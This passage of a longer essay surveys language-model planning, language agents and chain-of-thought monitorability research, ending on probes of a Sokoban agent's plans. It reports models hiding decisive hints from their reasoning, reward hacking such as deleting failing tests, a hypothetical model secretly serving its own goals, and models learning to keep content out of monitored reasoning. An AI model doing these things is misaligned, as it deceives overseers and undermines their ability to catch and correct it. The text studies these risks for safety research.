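LAMA began to fail at about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini produced some optimal plans for problems with more than 100. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as changes to a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini still solved many of these, although failures became common at smaller problem sizes. It used about 47 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, which suggests that it worked through the towers one at a time.

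These results overstate the language model's advantage. The planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with LAMA's 30 minutes in the Corrêa study. In the main tests each tower could also be cleared independently, so a short program written for Blocksworld could solve every instance. Gemini gained a large advantage by using this independence, which LAMA's general search did not do. Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini's plans as following the theoretical minimum almost exactly, but they report that it solved about 58% of the problems in the goal-block series and only 21% optimally.

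To guarantee a shortest plan, a planner usually uses A\*, a search method guided by a *heuristic*, an estimate *h*(*s*) of the remaining cost from state *s*. The guarantee holds if the estimate is never too high. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a heuristic for each domain along with a proof that it never overestimates. The proof checker Lean verified the proof. It was enough to prove two things:

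- *h*(*s*) = 0 whenever *s* satisfies the goal.
- *h*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*a*) + *h*(*s′*) whenever action *a*, with cost *c*(*a*), leads from *s* to *s′*.

Each action can then lower the estimate by no more than its own cost. Since the estimate ends at zero, it can't have started above the total cost of any plan.

For the lift domain, the heuristic is 2*W* + *R* + *F*, where *W* is the number of passengers waiting, *R* the number aboard and *F* the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger is waiting on floor 3 to go to 5, and another is waiting on floor 5 to go to 3. The estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, but the real minimum is 7 because the lift has to visit one of the floors twice.

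With these heuristics, the planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner that also guarantees shortest plans. On three new domains that no model could have seen, it solved 67 of 270 tasks to Scorpion's 51. Writing and proving a heuristic took about 70 minutes and $17 per domain, and the planner could then use it on any number of tasks without calling the language model again. Scorpion was ahead in four of the ten competition domains. The proofs don't cover claims that a task has no solution.

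Language models can improve general-purpose planners too. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), domain-independent heuristics that a model developed matched or beat those that specialists engineered by hand.

### Who writes the model of the world

In nearly all these tests, both systems receive a correct description of every action. Valmeekam and his co-authors pointed out in 2023 that planning in ordinary life involves finding out what actions are possible and what they do, as well as putting them in a workable order. Classical planners only do the ordering, so someone must describe the actions for them, and Cyc's history shows how much work that can take. A language model can start from an ordinary request such as "get these parcels delivered before the shop closes", because it has already learned a lot about parcels and shops from its training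 data.

Hand-written descriptions can also be wrong. LeanPlan checks certain assumptions before it uses a heuristic, and these checks exposed an error in the competition's training tasks. In one task, a floor tile was marked as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could move onto the same tile. A validator would have accepted a plan that included this move, because it checks plans against the same faulty description.

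Language models can write the PDDL for a planner, but describing a whole problem is much harder for them than translating a goal. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), six models each correctly translated more than 92% of the goals that video game testers had written informally. According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a planner could use only about 9% of the problem descriptions that language models wrote for tasks with 40 objects. Returning the planner's error messages to the language model raised this to about 42%. Many faulty descriptions had no grammatical errors but left out facts such as which places a road connects.

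*PDDLCoder* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model to solve planning problems described in ordinary text. In its main test, a model that wrote and revised PDDL for a planner succeeded 89.6% of the time, while the same model planning directly with a chain of thought succeeded 74.5% of the time. Two older methods of writing PDDL succeeded only 45.3% and 34.9% of the time, so using a planner helps only if the PDDL description is good enough.

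### The bitter lesson, premise by premise

Many researchers explain the decline of symbolic systems with an argument from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, who is known for his work on learning from rewards. It has five premises:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially.
2. Researchers usually plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, so they build in human knowledge, which helps in the short term.
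3. In the long run, built-in knowledge tends to hold a system back, because it complicates the design and makes extra computation harder to use.
4. Two general methods, search and learning, keep improving as computation grows. They overtook knowledge-based methods in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.
5. The contents of minds are, in Sutton's words, "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so nobody will finish writing them down.

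He concludes that researchers should build in methods for discovering knowledge, and leave out the knowledge itself.

Cyc supports the fifth premise, and XCON's maintenance problems support the third. The planning results are less straightforward because a classical planner relies mainly on search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, rather than on stored human knowledge. Fast Downward, for example, contains no facts about blocks or lifts. The benchmarks therefore compare search with learning more than they compare human knowledge with computation.

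These results suggest why learning gained more from cheap computation. If each extra step of a plan multiplies the search by four, a computer a thousand times faster lets the planner look only about five steps further. The amount of reasoning Gemini did grew in proportion to the length of the plan, so a thousand times as much might cover a plan a thousand times as long. This works only if the problem splits into parts and the model makes no mistakes. Planning in general has no such shortcut. Progress from GPT-3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro also came from new training methods and better data, so the benchmarks can't show how much of it came from computation.

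LeanPlan is the most interesting case for the third premise. Without a useful heuristic, its search solved 154 of the 900 competition tasks. Explicit knowledge about each domain, such as the lift formula, raised that to 281 without hindering the search. Such knowledge used to be limited because an expert had to write it, but a language model now does that for $17 a domain. This supports Sutton's advice not to rely on people to supply the knowledge, but it gives no reason to avoid storing knowledge in a form that people can read and a program can check.

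Planning also suits learned systems unusually well, because a program can generate as many practice problems as needed and check the answers. DeLong (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for Sutton's rule to hold. Success on PDDL tasks is weak evidence of how well learned systems will do on problems where nobody can check the answer.

### Human design and explicit search

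Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He had once argued against giving robots stored models of the world, but he did not think learning removed the need for human ingenuity. For most machine-learning problems, he wrote, "a human is needed to design a specific network architecture". An image-recognition network, for example, applies the same small filters across the whole picture because its designers knew that a cat's position doesn't change what it is. People also choose the training data and decide what counts as success.

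Brooks is right that no successful system consists of computation alone, and learned systems do contain human design. But his objection does not refute the claim that they need less new human work for each new ability. Someone must write a new description for every domain a planner is used in, whereas GPT-5's designers did not have to change the network for each of the eight planning domains.

AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining learning with search, which is a different problem for people who cite Go as a win for learning. One trained network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. An ordinary program then used the exact rules of the game to search through possible continuations, concentrating on the lines the networks rated highly. In 2017 DeepMind rated AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185 on the Elo scale used for chess and Go. Without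 search, its network rated 3,055, low enough that it would almost never beat the full system.

AlphaGo kept hand-written rules and an explicit search, much as a planner does, and used learning to judge positions, because nobody could write down how to do that. This is compatible with Sutton's essay, which recommends search as well as learning, but it counts against the common summary that learning made explicit reasoning unnecessary.

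### Chips and citations

Other explanations concern the conditions in which researchers worked. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge numbers of matrix multiplications that training requires. Graphics chips, developed for games and film, handled them well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

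This changes Sutton's first premise, because computation became cheaper faster for some methods than for others. Graphics chips made matrix multiplication very cheap, but they help much less with a program that follows a different branch at every step, as a planner does. The success of methods that rely on matrix multiplication then attracted money for more of these chips.

Hooker also notes that symbolic AI benefited from the languages and hardware of its time. LISP and Prolog, the main AI programming languages until the 1990s, were well suited to logic, and several special-purpose computers of the 1980s were designed for them. Her account therefore explains the long wait for neural networks better than why symbolic systems stalled. Hardware can't explain the low use of BDI languages either, since many run on the same machines as other Java programs.

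*Neurons Spike Back* (2018), by Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières, uses citations to trace the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks. It maps which authors were cited together and compares how often publications cited work from each side. Neural networks led early on, symbolic AI dominated from roughly the 1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks then moved far ahead. The paper also describes how neural-network researchers, long marginal in AI, redefined success as predicting new examples accurately, with less attention to whether a system's reasoning made sense to a person.

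Citations reflect researchers' attention, which can cause progress as well as result from it. With fewer students and grants, symbolic researchers had less chance of solving their problems. But neglect did not create those problems, because they came first. XCON's maintainers reported their difficulties in 1987, and Lenat was already writing about the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in 1985, when symbolic AI was still dominant and well funded.

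Planning is a useful comparison because researchers never stopped working on it. They held regular competitions and made planners much faster, yet language models still caught up within about three years of GPT-4's poor results. This makes it hard to blame the outcome on lack of effort alone. The social accounts explain the timing and completeness of the change better than they explain why hand-written systems were so hard to extend. They also leave open how well planners would perform if companies had spent as much on chips for searching through states as they have on chips for multiplying matrices. Hooker herself says such questions are hard to answer because nobody can rerun history with different hardware.

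## Language agents: beliefs, goals and reasoning written in ordinary language

A *language agent* is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, memories and plans as text. Anyone who reads English can read that text, so language agents seemed to restore the inspectability of symbolic agents without the work of writing rules. The benefit depends on how closely the text matches what the model then does. Researchers have tested this mainly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts.

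### A simulated town run on text

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville and ran them all on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They wrote a paragraph about each character's job and relationships, which the program split into separate starting memories. Isabella, who works in a cafe, also began by intending to hold a Valentine's Day party there. Park and colleagues point out that writing that a character "decides" something is shorthand. The model generates a sentence, and the program turns it into movement on a map.

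Each character has a *memory stream*, a dated list of sentences. Most are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The list soon grows too long for the model to read, so the program selects some memories before each decision. It gives every memory three scores:

- *Recency* falls by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, so one left alone for a week scores 0.43.
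- *Importance* is the model's own rating from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date.
- *Relevance* measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program calculates it by comparing lists of numbers that represent the two texts.

The program rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds the three together and gives the model as many of the top memories as will fit. Suppose that a customer asks Isabella about her week, and that the rescaled scores are these (the numbers are invented):

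| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is wiping the counter | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

If only one memory fits, the model reads about the party. The refrigerator stays in the file but has no effect on the reply.

The program runs a step called *reflection* when the total importance of recent events exceeds 150, which happens two or three times a game day. It gives the model the latest 100 memories and prompts it for three questions that those memories could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and prompts the model for general insights, with the numbers of the memories that support them. One insight was that a student named Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification (because of 1,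 2, 8, 15)". The program adds the insight to the memory stream, where later reflections can build on it.

The program also prompts the model to write a daily plan in five to eight parts, then to divide those parts into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Each entry has a place, a starting time and a duration. Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because each lunch was plausible on its own. At every time step, the program gives the model what the character has just observed and prompts it to decide whether the character should react. If so, the model rewrites the rest of the plan.

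### The same parts in a symbolic agent

Park and colleagues knew the older designs and mention TacAir-Soar as an early example of a believable agent. They thought such agents had been limited to procedures that people had written by hand. The parts nevertheless correspond quite closely:

| Generative agent | Closest symbolic equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Observation in the memory stream | Sentence in Shakey's model of the world | An observation counts only if the program retrieves it |
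| Reflection with a list of supporting memories | Chunk in Soar | Soar traces which data produced the result; the language model writes its own list of support |
| Retrieval score | Context of a BDI plan | Nobody states the conditions under which a memory matters |
| Entry in the daily plan | Intention of a BDI agent | The model can rewrite the entry at any time step |
| Question whether to react | Metalevel procedure in PRS | The model's judgement replaces a written rule |

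The designers gained agents that could handle a wider range of situations. When a user changed the status of Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and made breakfast again, although nobody had written a plan for kitchen fires. A BDI agent without such a plan would have failed to handle the event. Language agents also needed far more computation. Simulating two days in the lives of 25 characters took several days and cost thousands of dollars, whereas one workstation in the 1990s could run four TacAir-Soar pilots at about human speed.

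The party gives a small test of whether the characters' words predicted their behaviour. Twelve others heard about it and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three told an interviewer that they had something else to do. The other four expressed interest but had not planned to attend, so in BDI terms they had a desire without an intention. A host who relied on what the characters said would have expected nine guests instead of five.

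A reader of the memory stream could also find beliefs that had no influence on a decision, and miss beliefs that did because they weren't recorded there. A character named Tom replied that he wasn't sure there was a party, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella if there was one, because the program had retrieved one memory about the party and missed another. Another character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a belief that came from the model's training data and appeared nowhere in her memories.

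Correcting a Smallville character was less reliable than deleting a sentence from Shakey's model. A user could speak as the character's "inner voice", which made the model more likely to treat the words as an order but did not guarantee it. Characters' goals could also drift. Isabella rarely refused other characters' suggestions for the party, which included a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and she later said she was very interested in English literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to follow instructions had made the characters too agreeable.

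In the main experiment, 100 people ranked answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full design scored 29.9 on a scale like those used to rank game players. A version without memories, reflections or plans scored 21.2, and answers that crowdworkers wrote in character scored 23.0. These results show that each part made the characters more convincing but, like the ratings of BDI agents' explanations, they don't test faithfulness.

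### The case for goals in plain English

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, used Smallville as their main example of a safer kind of AI. They slightly overstate its results, writing that everyone in town was discussing one character's election campaign by the end of a day. Park and colleagues found that eight of the 25 agents knew of it after two days. But the argument depends more on the agents' design than on GPT-3.5's performance, and it concerns three problems with agents that learn from rewards.

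The first is *reward misspecification*, where designers reward something slightly different from what they want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted an agent to put a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would write the goal as "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the language model's common sense to interpret it.

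Even a correct reward can produce *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. One group trained agents to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When the agents were moved to a world with few chests and many keys, they kept collecting keys they could not use. A language agent told that keys are for opening chests should stop collecting them when it has enough. Its designer can also specify whether colour or shape matters, even if every object in the training world was both yellow and diagonal.

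The last problem is *uninterpretability*. A network's weights are unlabelled, and it may use one unit for unrelated things such as dogs and cars. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the language model inside a language agent is just as opaque. They compare it to a human brain, which is also hard to interpret, although people explain one another's behaviour well enough by beliefs and desires. A language agent has sentences that play those roles, stored in a file that anyone can read.

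The answers to the first two problems are weaker than they look, because the language model was itself trained. Developers train models partly on human approval, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite evidence that this can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. Writing the goal in English saves the user from designing a reward for the party, but the agent still depends on the rewards used to train the model. The constraints they suggest adding to the text, such as "Do not harm humans", are also weaker than those in Weld and Etzioni's planner, which tested every action against its constraints. A sentence in a prompt is just more input to the model, like the instruction that failed to protect Jason Lemkin's database.

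### From one in ten to one in a hundred

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also put numbers on the benefit. They start from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the chance that humanity permanently loses control to artificial general intelligence (AGI), given that someone builds it. Carlsmith splits the path to disaster into steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then work through two ways in which language agents might lower the figures:

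| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Small reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that rarely seek power are much harder to build than equally able ones that do | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
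| Product | about 0.1 | about 0.0005 | about 0.019 |

The original figures give 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. The revised ones give 0.05% and 1.9%, reductions of about 200-fold and fivefold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge the overall reduction to be roughly tenfold. They say they find it difficult to assign precise probabilities, and the two columns illustrate the argument more than they support a particular number.

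The reductions also all depend on the English being a good guide to what the agent will do. If it isn't, writing goals in English doesn't make an agent easier to align, less likely to go wrong on odd inputs, or easier to catch and switch off. Take the large reduction, but suppose there is a 10% chance that the text is no guide at all and Carlsmith's figure still applies. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1%, which is the tenfold reduction they propose. If the chance of useless text is 50%, the risk only halves.

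### Whether the text means what it says

Writing "Organize a Valentine's Day party" in an agent's goal file does not guarantee that the agent will pursue that goal, because the file only stores text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, GPT-10, that has developed its own goals and writes party plans that secretly serve them, while the goal file looks the same as it would if the agent were pursuing the party.

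They reply that the architecture gives each sentence its role. The program supplies some sentences as goals and others as memories, asks the model for a plan, and carries it out, so an observer can work out what a sentence means to the agent from how it affects the plans. They expect that if someone asks GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, its answers will match how it would change the plan if circumstances changed. They also argue that people could detect a long-term scheme, because the model's weights don't change while the agent runs and the scheme would need notes in the memory stream, where people could read them. They add that the model has no reason to mislead anyone, since nobody has told it that its answers control an agent.

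That last assumption holds less well now that developers train models specifically to work as agents and list the available tools in the prompt. The point about memory is stronger, but it covers only schemes that need notes. A tendency trained into the weights is present at every call, so it can shape each new plan without leaving an entry in the file.

The reply also omits the main difference between a language agent and a symbolic one. When a BDI program drops the goal of delivering a parcel, the interpreter removes the intention and all its remaining steps, as it is written to do for every goal and plan. Deleting the same goal from a language agent's file only shortens the text sent to the model, and the trained network determines what the robot does next. The robot may stop, or it may carry on because an older memory mentions a parcel for room 12.

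This flexibility can also help a language agent, which would probably understand "never mind about the parcel" without the special plan that the BDI robot needed. McDermott's objection to suggestive labels applies differently to language agents. Cyc would reach the same conclusions if its symbols had random names, whereas the words in a language agent's file affect what the agent does. But that effect comes from training, and no one has specified it.

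The move to language agents weakens verification most. AJPF can check a formula about an agent's goals because the interpreter's rules fix what the agent may do next. A program could easily read the goals in a language agent's file, but to prove how the agent would act on them, it would have to account for every possible output of a network with billions of weights.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that a model's stated reasons match its behaviour can at least be tested. They discuss a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which found that a remark such as "I think the answer is (B)" could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which would then justify answer B without mentioning the remark. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons for not worrying much: a language agent's prompts would not be biased in this way, and GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes when they tried similar prompts.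 The first reason no longer holds, because agents now read web pages and emails written by strangers. Later experiments are relevant to the second.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that write long chains of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They gave each model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured the answer, data attached to the question that contained the answer, and a statement that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access.

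If the model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint was almost certainly the reason, and Chen and colleagues corrected for changes that would have happened by chance. Knowing the reason, they then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. Debrief had similarly removed a fact and replayed a pilot's decision, but it did this to find the reasons for the decision.

Claude's explanations mentioned the hint that decided its answer in 25% of such cases on average, and R1's did in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions.

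Chen and colleagues then tested whether more training would help. Rewarding a model for correct answers on difficult tasks raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on the easier questions and 20% on the harder ones. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

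These are poor results for faithful explanation, and a symbolic program would have done better, since a trace of its rules includes every fact they used. The results are weaker evidence about whether a person could catch an agent doing something complicated. A model can copy a hinted answer without any intermediate steps, so it could use the hint without writing about it, but harmful plans in the real world will often take more work.

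### When the model has to write its working down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for reading chains of thought despite such results, partly because of how language models compute. A model passes data through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow has to continue at the next token, and results from the last layers can get back to the first ones only through the text. For hard enough tasks, the chain of thought therefore works as the model's scratch paper, and a monitor that reads it sees part of the actual computation. Models also tend to reason openly when they don't have to, but further training could change that.

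Korbak and colleagues describe monitoring a model's written reasoning as an imperfect and possibly fragile safety method, and they recommend using it alongside others. They also ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. For example, a design that let models reason in numbers instead of words would leave no written reasoning to monitor.

Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested the argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They repeated earlier experiments on unfaithful reasoning but made the undesirable behaviour too hard for a model to manage without working through several steps. For instance, a hint might give the answer only after a calculation. The models then revealed in their chains of thought what they were doing. Emmons and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments had mostly caught after-the-fact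 justifications. When the text is part of the computation, a model that leaves out the crucial steps fails at the task.

The evaluation group METR similarly reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that monitors caught over 50 percentage points more of GPT-5's misbehaviour when they could read its reasoning. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR offers two possible explanations: it had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and its monitors already caught Claude very often from its actions alone.

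*Monitorability* is a more modest aim than faithfulness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test because the test is out of date. The real cause may be that training rewarded it for passing tests. The explanation would then be unfaithful, but a monitor that read it could still stop the deletion. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness. Monitorability is not enough for an investigator who wants to know why something happened, or for a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

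### How OpenAI measured it

Melody Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI turned this aim into a set of 13 tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In each one, a second model acts as the monitor and reads what the first model wrote. As *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) explains in reusing some of them, the tests come in three types:

| Type | What the researchers know | What the monitor has to find |
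|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the input, such as a hint, altered the model's behaviour | Signs of that influence in the reasoning |
| Process | Which steps lead to a correct solution | Evidence that the model took such steps |
| Outcome-property | Whether the final output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution | Whether the output has that property, without seeing it |

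A monitor could catch every case of cheating by raising the alarm every time, so the score also has to penalise false alarms. For outcome-property tests, *The First Few Tokens Matter* uses the geometric mean

√(sensitivity × specificity),

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores √0.72, or about 0.85. One that flags everything scores zero.

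Guan and colleagues found most leading models of 2025 fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. Longer chains of thought were generally more informative, which fits Korbak's scratch-paper argument. This suggests that a developer could match a larger model's ability by letting a smaller model reason for longer, which would make it easier to monitor but use more computation. Training with rewards did not noticeably reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI had reached.

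Monitorability doesn't depend only on how much a model writes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the same kinds of test to two related models, Gemma and DiffusionGemma. DiffusionGemma wrote less on every test but was about as monitorable.

### Longer tasks without written working

If reasoning text is informative because a model needs to write it, then the safety of relying on that text depends on how much the model can do without writing. Researchers measure this by asking for an immediate answer and recording how long the same problems take a skilled person. For earlier models, AISI put the limit at mathematics problems that take a strong student about 6 minutes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that take about 40 minutes.

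A separate test with a wider range of tasks gave broadly similar results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

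These times describe how hard the problems are for people, and a model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning cannot necessarily plan sabotage that would take a person 40 minutes to plan. But the range of tasks for which the scratch-paper argument gives any assurance has shrunk quickly. Researchers would have to repeat Emmons and colleagues' experiments with harder tasks to show that current models still need to write out their reasoning.

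OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which The Stack quotes, also reports a "substantial decrease" in how monitorable the model's reasoning is compared with earlier models. In OpenAI's tests, its reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning cannot fully explain the drop. Tomek Korbak, who by then worked at OpenAI, wrote that he was deeply worried by the trend because the company's safety strategy had no good substitute for reading chains of thought.

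Another concern is how far a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found little such control in any leading model. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that training with rewards and training on text from other models can both increase this control. Better basic prediction of text also improves reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor in this way as they grow more capable.

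Both measurements are stand-ins for monitorability, and OpenAI calls them imperfect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the link between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the choice of test. A model that can leave something out when told to may never do so in ordinary use.

AISI had warned of such a decline in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews. AISI then tracked the warning signs in models that developers submitted for testing before release. It published the results on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and an accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In the technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are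 weakening, some faster than they had expected. Besides the mathematics results, they found that recent models are better than earlier ones at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when instructed to. The models still had trouble keeping this up over very long texts, and AISI has no figures for how often models do anything similar without an instruction.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The step most at risk in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimate is the assumption that people can detect a dangerous plan and disable the agent in time. They had hoped to support that step with tools that look for a model's beliefs inside the network, so that people would not have to rely on what the model writes. Researchers have since used such tools to read plans from the activity of much smaller networks.

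## The Sokoban agent: finding plans inside a trained network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level impossible to finish. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards. They read its planned pushes from its internal numbers, then changed the numbers and got it to follow different plans. The network had developed this way of representing plans during training, whereas Shakey's plans were readable because people had designed the notation.

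### A network without a planner

The network's design comes from DeepMind. Many earlier agents for such puzzles had built-in planning mechanisms, such as a procedure for simulating future moves or a network shaped like a search tree. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, left these out to see whether planning would develop anyway. They thought a network that learned its own procedure might find one better suited to the task. They trained the network with *model-free* reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to earn more reward without giving the agent a separate model of what its moves do.

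After a billion training steps, their network solved 99% of test levels, compared with 84% for a design that simulated future moves and 57% for a tree-shaped one. It also solved more levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. But many rules of thumb together might have produced the same behaviour.

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent lost 0.01 points per step and gained 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

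The network has three layers, and each keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all the layers three times. Each update, or *tick*, mixes a square's numbers mainly with those of neighbouring squares. The researchers therefore knew where to look for information about a given square, but not what each number represented.

### Reading the plan with a probe

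Bush and colleagues first chose a concept useful for planning, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. To get the correct answers, they let the agent finish each game and recorded what it did. The second concept was how the agent would next step onto the square.

They then trained a *linear probe*, a very simple program that tries to read the answer from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Let *g* be the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. For each answer *k*, the probe has 32 weights *w*ₖ and calculates the score

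*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*,

which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. It chooses the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights, the probe could hardly solve Sokoban by itself, so if it predicts pushes well, the network must already have done most of the work.

Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of predicted pushes that happen) with recall *R* (the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts):

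F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For pushes to the right, the second-layer probe had a precision of 0.919 and a recall of 0.913, giving an F1 of 0.916. As a baseline, they trained similar probes on the visible board instead of the network's numbers:

| Next push off the square | Probe on the network, layer 2 | Baseline that sees the square | Baseline that sees the square and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
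| Up | 0.91 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Down | 0.93 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Left | 0.92 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Never | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Probes for the agent's own steps were less accurate, with F1 scores of about 0.82 for each direction in the same layer.

Drawing the predicted pushes as arrows produces a map of the plan, with routes that usually connect boxes to targets. Some maps have a wrong or missing arrow. If a probe detects 92% of pushes and its errors are independent, it will detect every push in a ten-push route only about 43% of the time. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true figure higher, but someone reading the map still can't assume that every arrow is right.

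### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues drew the map after every tick, which let them watch the plan develop. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the first plan took a box down a corridor, which looked like the shortest way to a target. But the agent would have blocked the corridor behind the box and been unable to get round to push it sideways. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked.

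The researchers also built levels in which the obvious first push sealed off a corridor that had another box and target at its far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed to stand still for three steps to do as well. This fits the maps, in which a route had to extend from the far end back to the entrance before the plan for the first push changed.

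When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round in the examples they show. But when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept the old plan. They suspect that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching.

### Changing the plan

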